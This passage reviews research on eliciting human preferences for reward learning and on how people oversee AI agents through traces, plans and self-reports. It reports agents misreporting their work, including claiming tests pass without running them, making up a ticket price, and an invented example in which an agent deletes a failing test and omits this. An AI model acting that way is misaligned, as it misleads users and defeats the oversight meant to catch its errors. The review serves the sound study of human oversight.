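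### Robots trained on each set of choices

De Heuvel and colleagues trained one reward function on the 775 choices from each interface. They then trained a policy on a mixture of 20% learned reward and 80% ordinary reward for tasks like reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. A baseline policy used only the ordinary reward. These are averages over 1,000 random scenes:

| Source of the choices | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Collisions |
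|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 5.8% |
| Top-down video | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 5.8% |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 4.9% |
| None (baseline) | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 5.2% |

The robot trained on VR choices kept 13 centimeters farther from the person than the one trained on top-down choices, which matches the direction in which people's choices differed between the two views. But although people chose shorter, more direct paths on video than in VR, the robot trained on first-person video took the longest and most roundabout routes.

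One possible reason is luck in training, since reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from the same data depending on the random numbers it uses. The paper describes one reward function and one policy for each interface, with no repeated runs. Testing on 1,000 scenes measures these four policies precisely, but it can't show whether another policy trained on the same VR choices would also keep 1.33 meters away. The differences in collisions are small enough that they could be due to chance even for these four policies.

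Training ten policies per interface would show how much policies from the same interface vary. Training another ten on choices drawn at random from all three interfaces would show how much policies differ when the interface can't be the cause. Until someone does this, the study's advice to use one interface throughout a project is more a sensible precaution than a proven way to avoid changing the robot's behavior.

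### Partial return and regret

In de Heuvel and colleagues' study, any effect on people's choices was a side effect of the display. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change choices on purpose. A training program has to assume a rule for how people choose between clips, and it learns the wrong reward if people use a different one. Researchers usually look for a more realistic rule, but this team tried to get people to follow the rule that the program assumes.

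They concentrated on two rules. Under the partial-return model, people favor the clip that contains more reward. This is the assumption in the original clip-comparison loop and most later work. Under the regret model, people favor the clip with better decisions. Regret is the amount of reward that a clip's decisions cost, compared with the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results, it is:

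regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

Both models put their quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula, except that lower regret is better.

The experiments used a game in which a van drives around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1, and reaching the goal is worth 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 44. In clip A it drives three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin on the last one. In clip B it drives three squares toward the goal. (The layout is invented, but the rewards are from the study.)

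| | Clip A: away, with a coin | Clip B: toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best total from where the clip ends | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 44 − 39 = 5 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

With β at 1, the partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose A, because its score is one point higher than B's. The regret model predicts that more than 99% will choose B. If people choose B and the program assumes partial return, it can fit their choices only by giving extra reward to the squares that the van crossed in B.

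Without special training or wording, participants made choices that fit regret better than partial return. In two of the experiments, these participants chose the clip with lower regret about 69% of the time and the clip with more reward about 54% of the time. Partial return remains popular partly because it is much easier to compute. To calculate regret, a program has to work out the best possible play under every reward function it considers.

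### Three ways to change people's choices

All participants first learned the game and its rewards. In one experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret but received no instruction to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities, practiced choosing by it with feedback, and then judged new clips. In a variation, participants learned the rule in the van game and were tested in a space game with different rewards.

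The last method changed only the question people answered. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should encourage people to think about partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should encourage them to think about regret.

The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

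| Method | People per group | Partial return, control → changed | Regret, control → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had the largest effects in the original game, but people running a real project can't do this because they are still trying to learn the reward. Training worked for both rules in the original game but only for partial return in the new one, where people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate. Rewording the question moved choices toward partial return by about 10 percentage points but had no significant effect on regret, perhaps because people were already thinking about good decisions.

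Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the reward in the clip and how promising the van's final position was. The question didn't significantly change how well people's choices fit that rule, but it made them fit the regret model significantly better.

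In the training and wording experiments, each group's hundreds of choices came from only nine or ten participants, and the significance tests treat those choices as independent. The researchers also excluded many people for failing checks of attention or understanding, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned about regret, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

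Changing people's choices usually helped the program too, as it more often learned a reward that led to near-perfect play when it assumed the rule people had been encouraged to follow. An exception was training people in partial return in the original game, which often produced rewards that led to poor play. The clips included too few cases in which one path reached the goal early, and results improved when the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons of this kind.

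### Interpreting people's standards or replacing them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their goals without changing the goals. They point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. Someone can consistently say both, and a program errs only if it mistakes a judgment of the decision for a judgment of the outcome. On this reading, a clearer question makes the same person's answers easier to interpret.

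The other reading is that the designer's standard replaces the rater's. After training, the main question was no longer about preference. The partial-return group had to say which path had the highest score so far, a rule they only partly believed in. When asked afterward how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the group that learned about regret.

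The experiments can't show whether the training preserves people's own goals or overwrites them, because participants brought no goals of their own and the researchers taught everyone the same one.

Whether replacement is a problem depends on the raters' role. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge language models. They may apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have some authority to decide how the system should behave. Teaching raters a rule is unobjectionable in the first role, but it would spoil the evidence in a study of what pedestrians want and make a public vote on sidewalk robots a sham. Coyne notes that the wording of a question can suggest one of these roles, for example by asking which answer best fits company policy.

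A better test would use people with different goals, such as store owners who want fast deliveries and pedestrians who want plenty of room. Researchers could first measure those goals without clips, for example by letting each person adjust a real robot's speed and passing distance. They would then give both groups the same rater training and use each group's choices to train a separate robot. If the rater training only makes choices easier to interpret, the robots should still behave differently, and each group should prefer its own in a blind trial on a sidewalk. If the rater training replaces people's standards, the robots should behave alike.

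In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order to find out whether raters have stable views. These checks can expose unstable answers, as when one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But a rater who has learned to apply the designer's rule would pass them easily, so consistent answers would not be enough to show that the preferences are genuine.

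Both readings also assume that people have a standard before they see the interface. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often form a preference only when asked for one, using whatever stands out at that moment. This seems plausible for robot paths, since few people have a settled opinion on whether a robot should pass them at 1.2 or 1.3 meters. If people have no opinion yet, the interface can influence the one they form, but it has none to reveal or replace. There is then a good argument for asking people under conditions close to those in which they will meet the robot.

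### Giving raters more control

People don't always follow a number they are shown. In the study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it, to help when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with less reward, because a movement can score well but look clumsy. The volunteers knew that the number was only a tiebreaker, which may be why it influenced them less than the numbers in the van game influenced people. The study had no group without the numbers, so it can't show how much the numbers influenced the volunteers.

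Some newer interfaces let raters choose what to judge. For one task in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watched two side-by-side videos of a robot putting toast on a plate, wrote their own criteria and picked the better video on each. This can reveal a standard the designers hadn't thought of. People also answered about 1.85 times as fast as when they gave a single overall preference, mainly because they could give several answers after watching a pair once. For three other tasks, the researchers set the criteria themselves, which is closer to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' approach.

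Raters can also choose which behaviors to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a circular chart that sorts an agent's behaviors into clusters. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how raters pick a group of behaviors on the chart, see suggested groups to compare it with, and then judge two groups side by side. Experts produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time than with ordinary pairs, and the trained policy earned 69% more reward than the baseline. The interface takes more effort to learn and use. A choice between groups may also hide exceptions, since a rater could prefer one group overall but dislike some behaviors in it.

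## Reviewing the action logs of AI agents, 2026

The raters in those experiments mostly compared pairs of short clips. Someone who asks an AI agent to buy tickets or fix a program usually gets one finished run of many steps and has to decide whether to accept the result. They can often open the agent's full log but rarely have time to read it all. In 2026 several research groups studied how people review these logs and whether a better display helps them find mistakes.

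### What the supervisor sees

A trace is the step-by-step record of a software agent's actions, often with text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and runs code. Magentic-UI's display has five main parts.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
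| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take, which the user can edit before it starts |
| Steps | A description of each action |
| Step summaries | A short account of each group of actions |
| Screenshots | Pictures of the browser at regular intervals, plus a live view while the agent works |
| Final answer | The result, with a summary of how the agent reached it |

A person supervising a coding agent typically sees a plan, the commands the agent ran, test results and a diff, which shows the changed lines of code. In logs that include screenshots, most of the rest is the agent's own account of its work, so users mainly have the screenshots to check it against. The agent's final answer may also cover only part of what it did.

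### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

The first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. Each ran three tasks at once, since people are likely to do other things while a slow agent works. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits.

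| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

Only one recipe list was fully correct, and the researchers counted four others as acceptable. These figures reflect the combined work of the person and the agent, so they don't show how often people overlooked a mistake they could have caught.

In six people's runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. An estimate like this is easy to miss because everything after it can be correct. If the agent guesses $5 too low for one child's daily ticket, the savings over four visits come out $20 too low, and a user who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

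The question also had more than one reasonable answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people realized this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. At the aquarium, people had to tick a box to claim the resident price. In a similar task about the Seattle Children's Museum, where all the prices were on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family was local. Such assumptions are hard to find in a list of steps, because the agent can make them without taking any step.

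The log can also be false. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, and the log listed all three items as in the cart. The participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Other participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

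Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The requirements display listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had reportedly met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. The researchers wrote all three displays by hand, and the full trace was always available.

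In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task. They judged whether the answer was correct or said they had too little information to tell. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
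| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The figures for wrong answers don't establish a clear ranking, because they come from 23 judgments per display, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct, and the tasks differed between displays. With the flowchart, people had to notice that a link to dog genome files led to the wrong database. With the requirements display, they had to notice that a list of gyms near the Mothman Museum in West Virginia included three that didn't belong. The error in the gym list may have been easier to find.

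The scoring also varied between displays. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment because the evidence was inconclusive. They did this for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each other display, which may have raised the citation display's score.

Participants also spent about two minutes longer per task with the requirements display and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of the display's advantage may have come from extra reading. Participants liked the full trace least overall, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well each would support checking put it first on average.

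### The third study

In the third study, which made a fairer comparison, twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new design. The researchers balanced the order of the designs and their tasks across participants. Half of the answers were wrong. The new design added requirements and assumptions to the trace, with links to the steps and screenshots that supported them. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red X meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. People had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

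Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
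| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are so wide that the new design could have made accuracy moderately worse or much better. The same is true of speed, so the finding that people caught errors faster is only suggestive.

The share of correct judgments rose from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new design, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Judging from the paper's averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the new design did not help them find more mistakes. The gain came from the right answers, since people wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new design.

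The confidence results are more worrying. When people using the ordinary trace accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 5.05 if it was right and 3.64 if it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful sign of a mistake. With the new design, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so low confidence no longer signaled a mistake. This is roughly the opposite of the result with the Pac-Man summaries, where better clips improved people's choices but often left their confidence unchanged.

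However, there were only 11 missed errors with each design. The interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero, and it was calculated as if several judgments by one person came from different people. The result needs repeating with a larger group.

The results could also differ in everyday use. Many participants checked answers by doing the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life. The agents in the second and third studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to notice.

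### A reasonable process and a wrong result

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think displays focused on the overall process encourage this mistake. The flowchart's low score fits that view, though differences between the tasks could also explain the score.

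A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because wrong answers often come from sensible processes too. In the aquarium task, an agent that looks up the prices, multiplies by four and subtracts is doing what a careful person would. The mistake is within one of those steps, and a summary of them doesn't show it.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable-looking process should raise the probability that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. If a separate check passed 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a pass should raise the probability to 83%. The participants seem to have treated a reasonable-looking process as if it were a check of this kind.

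Check marks can make this worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't. Someone who reads in the trace that the agent found the youth price and then sees a check mark beside "youth price" is seeing the same claim twice. The researchers suggest that the check marks may have contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test a version without them, so the extra links and highlighting could also be responsible.

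People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed the error elsewhere. It was especially hard to tell whether the agent had looked in enough places. One participant said it was possible to check individual facts but not whether a search was complete. Similarly, people in the earlier Pong study reacted much less to situations missing from a summary than to visible mistakes.

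The list of assumptions addresses part of this problem because it shows the user choices that never appeared as steps. Participants in the second study praised it, and two of them used it to find errors. The researchers wrote the list by hand, but a real product would need software that recognizes when an agent has assumed something.

Removing the process from the display isn't a good solution either, because people also used the process to find real errors, such as a criterion the agent had skipped. Some felt lost when the requirements display separated facts from the steps that produced them.

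### Better results with VibeTrace

A study of coding agents was much more encouraging. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, a visual display for the coding agent OpenCode. It draws the agent's actions as a branching diagram, with a different icon for each type. Failed actions are red, and clicking an action opens the matching part of the log. The user can also return to an earlier step and have the agent start a new branch from there without losing the work before it.

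In the experiment, 20 people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real session. They had to identify what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Everyone saw five sessions in VibeTrace and five in OpenCode's ordinary text log. The sessions shown in VibeTrace in one version of the questionnaire were shown as text logs in the other.

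| | Text log | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. People gave about one more correct answer in five, in less than half the time.

The contrast with Magentic-UI is most likely due to the difference in tasks. Yan and colleagues asked about events in the trace, so the trace contained the answers. Anyone asked to locate an error also learns that there is one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and sometimes the trace lacked the decisive fact, such as the real price of a ticket.

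The studies also measured different things. Yan and colleagues didn't ask how confident people were or whether the agent's final result was correct. A person could answer all ten of their questions and still accept a program that does the wrong thing, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that a better display leaves wrong answers undetected.

Differences in design may also explain some of the contrast. Yan and colleagues had interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by agents and wanted to see evidence of what had happened. VibeTrace therefore shows recorded actions and marks failures during the run in red, whereas the green check marks in the other study were based on the agent's claims. VibeTrace was also compared with an easier baseline, a plain text log, while the ordinary Magentic-UI trace already had screenshots linked to the steps.

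The flowchart result suggests that the task matters more than the design. Both the flowchart and VibeTrace show a run as actions joined by lines, yet the flowchart had the lowest score for wrong answers in its study. Unlike VibeTrace, though, the flowchart showed only the main actions and didn't mark failures in red. A direct test would show people finished runs in VibeTrace with no red marks, half of them with wrong results, and ask whether each result was right and how sure they were. If people still did better than with the text log, the display would explain much more of VibeTrace's advantage.

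### Visible failures and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how visible a coding agent's faults were. The 36 participants each completed Python programming tasks under three conditions, in which the agent produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

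This supports the task-based explanation. A red mark in VibeTrace is a visible failure, while an invented ticket price is more like a silent defect. Some participants who missed defects ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish feeling vigilant from being vigilant. An employer who counted clicks or time spent on a review could mistake one for the other.

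In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI tools described a similar pattern. Several had realized only afterward that they had stopped checking. One became more careful after an AI tool cited an article that didn't exist. An obvious failure like this can restore people's attention, but an agent that makes only subtle mistakes gives them no such warning.

Making failures visible also has a drawback, because many of them don't matter. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors made by agents using web browsers and office software. The agents later corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, then noticed the mistake and started again. A supervisor who intervened at every error would often do so when the agent would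 have corrected itself.

One VibeTrace user encountered both harmless and consequential errors when he asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page. One branch of the trace had three errors marked in red. The first was a web search that hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to write files, so the web page never appeared. The user opened each error, but he learned the cause from a summary at the end of the run. The summary was correct, but the developers in the interviews had said they distrusted accounts of this kind.

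### Plans and interventions

Supervision can also start before there is a trace to read. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people saw more reliably than it affected their ability to correct those actions. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, these strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening as much.

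Suppose, for example, that an agent does something problematic in 40% of tasks and the supervisor corrects half of these problems, leaving 20% of tasks with an uncorrected problem. If planning halves the number of problematic actions and the supervisor still corrects half of them, that figure falls to 10%. The system is safer, but the supervisor is just as likely to miss any given problem. A company that reported only the drop from 20% to 10% could give the impression that its human reviewers had become more effective.

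Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgment, and a stop button alone wasn't enough. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement doesn't by itself make supervision effective. Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and the clearest context-dependent differences were in trust.

Plans can mislead people who use them to judge finished work, because an agent may follow a sensible plan badly or depart from it. In the aquarium task, "find the ticket prices" is a good item in a plan, but the agent can still make up a price after someone approves the plan.

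### How developers check agents' work

People in experiments know that their job is to look for mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they supervise agents in their ordinary work. Almost none of them watched an agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. The developers put more effort into giving instructions beforehand, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the finished code.

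They relied on four shortcuts for that review:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One said of the steps after the plan, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They spot-checked by glancing over file names, the names and inputs of functions, or the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit."

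These shortcuts save a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations to how much work agents produce. But the experiments exposed a weakness in each. Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects passed the automatic checks, and Wen and colleagues trained a model to write small programs that passed people's simple tests but failed harder ones. A reviewer who glances at the agent's summary sees only what the agent put there. One developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data flowed through its code, then used the diagram to check large changes. The diagram can reveal a missing component, but if the agent has misunderstood the code, the diagram may repeat the mistake.

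Some developers adjusted how closely they reviewed an agent's work to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This makes sense if people can tell in advance which work is important, though a prototype can end up in a real product.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Agents now often work on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it is unclear whether a quick look at the end is still enough for runs that long.

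A larger and more recent survey suggests that reading traces is still uncommon. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents write, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

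The survey also covered how developers check an agent's actions, separately from how they review its code. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, open a file or connect to the internet. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The developers were describing their own habits, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

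Even careful code review can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent's action may leave no sign in the code. An agent might fix a bug correctly but also read a file of passwords and send it to an outside server. To catch this, the reviewer needs the record of actions. The same display may not work well for catching a made-up ticket price, because that requires evidence about the result, and a convincing record of actions can make the error harder to notice.

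Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without a close look for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to look closely at actions before approving them.

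Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and the survey showed no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards.

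## What agents' own reports leave out, 2026

Few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or checked logs of their agents' actions. The rest have to rely mainly on the changed code and the self-report, the agent's message to the user describing what it did. In most of the earlier experiments, somebody other than the agent pointed the camera, picked the clips or designed the display, but a self-report comes from the same language model that did the work. If the model is wrong about whether it ran a test, the report can repeat the mistake. Rewording a report is also easier than doing better work, so training on users' approval may improve an agent's reports faster than its work.

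Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its reports cover. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. The software around the agent records each call automatically, so the agent doesn't write the log. The researchers sorted the contents of the log, the agent's stated plan and its final report into six types of action, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE (running a command or test), then compared the log with the plan and the report.

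### The measures on a six-step session

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the login code and run the tests. Afterward it reports that it did exactly that. The log of this invented session is different:

| Step | Logged action | Type | Mentioned in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the settings file | READ | Yes |
| 2 | Reads the login code | READ | No |
| 3 | Edits the login code | WRITE | Yes |
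| 4 | Searches the tests | READ | No |
| 5 | Deletes a failing test | WRITE | No |
| 6 | Edits the login code again | WRITE | No |

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action. Here, the claims match two of the six logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The false claim about running the tests matches no action, so it doesn't affect the score.

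Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied. In this case the list would be READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. Two of those entries match actions in the log, and the score (known as F1) is:

2 × matches / (entries in the list + actions in the log) = 4/9 = 0.44

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. It is based on the longest series of action types that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, with gaps allowed. Here that series is READ, WRITE, which covers two of the plan's three steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

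The last measure, which the researchers call repair, shows whether the report resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = (longest series shared with the plan − longest series shared with the log) / length of the report

All three steps in the report match the plan, and two match the log, so repair is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. If the agent had instead reported reading the settings, editing the login code and deleting a test, repair would be (2 − 3)/3, or −0.33.

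### One action in eleven

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Recoverability averaged 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. That description is generous, because recoverability is an F1 score rather than a share of actions. A list with no wrong entries would score 0.20 if it covered only a ninth of the actions, and it would give only their types, not which files the agent changed.

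Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Four claims can match at most four of 59 actions, or 7%, and a list of four correct actions would score 0.13 for recoverability. A claim such as "I read all 20 test files" describes 20 actions but counts as one.

Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the work needed fixing. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a fuller report is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

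Across the 2,327 sessions for which repair could be calculated, its median was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose strongly with divergence, by an average of 0.77 as divergence went from 0 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Lucy Suchman's argument from the 1980s that people seem to follow plans largely because they reconstruct events that way afterward.

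Part of the relationship between divergence and repair follows from their definitions. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in order within the log. The report then shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, so repair can't be above zero. Positive values become possible as divergence increases. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but this doesn't remove the link. They could find out how much of the effect is real by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session. If repair rose just as steeply with divergence in these mismatched sets, the reports would not be drifting toward their own plans.

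Departing from a plan is not a fault in itself. Agents skipped 28% of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to change the code when an agent had diverged widely from its plan. The risk is that a user who reads a report resembling the plan won't realize the agent did something else.

### A check that failed

Language models did two of the steps in this analysis, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked both by hand. One model picked out the intentions in an agent's writing. Of the 171 it found in a sample, 138 (81%) were really there, which the researchers considered good enough.

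The other model decided whether the log supported a claim that simple matching rules couldn't place. On 99 such claims, it agreed with the hand coding only 56% of the time:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model was also far too lenient, accepting 66 of the claims when hand coding accepted 36. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's finding that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. The hand-coded figures can't replace that percentage, because the sample contained only claims that the rules had failed to match. The leniency is less of a problem for measuring omission, since it would make reports look more complete than they were.

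Some agents have made claims that their logs don't support. One reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files but never running them. Another reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code, but its log showed only that it had inspected existing work. Either claim could still have been true because of something outside the log.

### Which omissions matter

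A good summary has to leave out most steps. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many. Two researchers reviewed 96 runs by web-browsing agents and marked the steps someone would need to see to check the answer. They marked only 25% of the steps. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, hitting login walls and repeating failed searches. Leaving out many steps is therefore not a defect in itself, since a report that listed every step would be as tiring to read as the log.

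In the six-step session, a user doesn't need to know about steps 2, 4 and 6, but a developer who knew about the deleted test in step 5 would probably not accept the work. Yet adding step 5 to the report would reduce omission from 67% to 50%, the same as adding step 2. Leaving out step 5 also makes the work look better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call overestimation error.

A more useful standard is whether the missing fact would change what the user does next. Such facts include assumptions and missing checks, which may not appear in the log, and actions that are hard to undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 hard-to-undo commands, such as deleting whole folders, which made up 0.3% of all actions. If every report left them out, the overall omission rate would hardly change. A better study would have developers mark, before seeing the report, the facts they would want to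 know, and then measure how many of those the report contains.

### Misreported progress that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for places where the developer corrected or objected to the agent. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and two experts who checked a sample of 200 judged 93% to be genuine. In 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming that something incomplete or untested was finished. In one pattern, the agent reported that a feature worked and the developer immediately replied that it still failed.

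In more than a quarter of the misreports, the agent also broke an explicit instruction. For example, an agent might say it had met a requirement when the file the developer asked for was missing.

These figures don't show how often reports are wrong. The 22.6% is a share of the problems developers complained about, so it excludes any false "all tests pass" that nobody checked. The study also isn't independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, because more than a quarter of its sessions come from the same collection.

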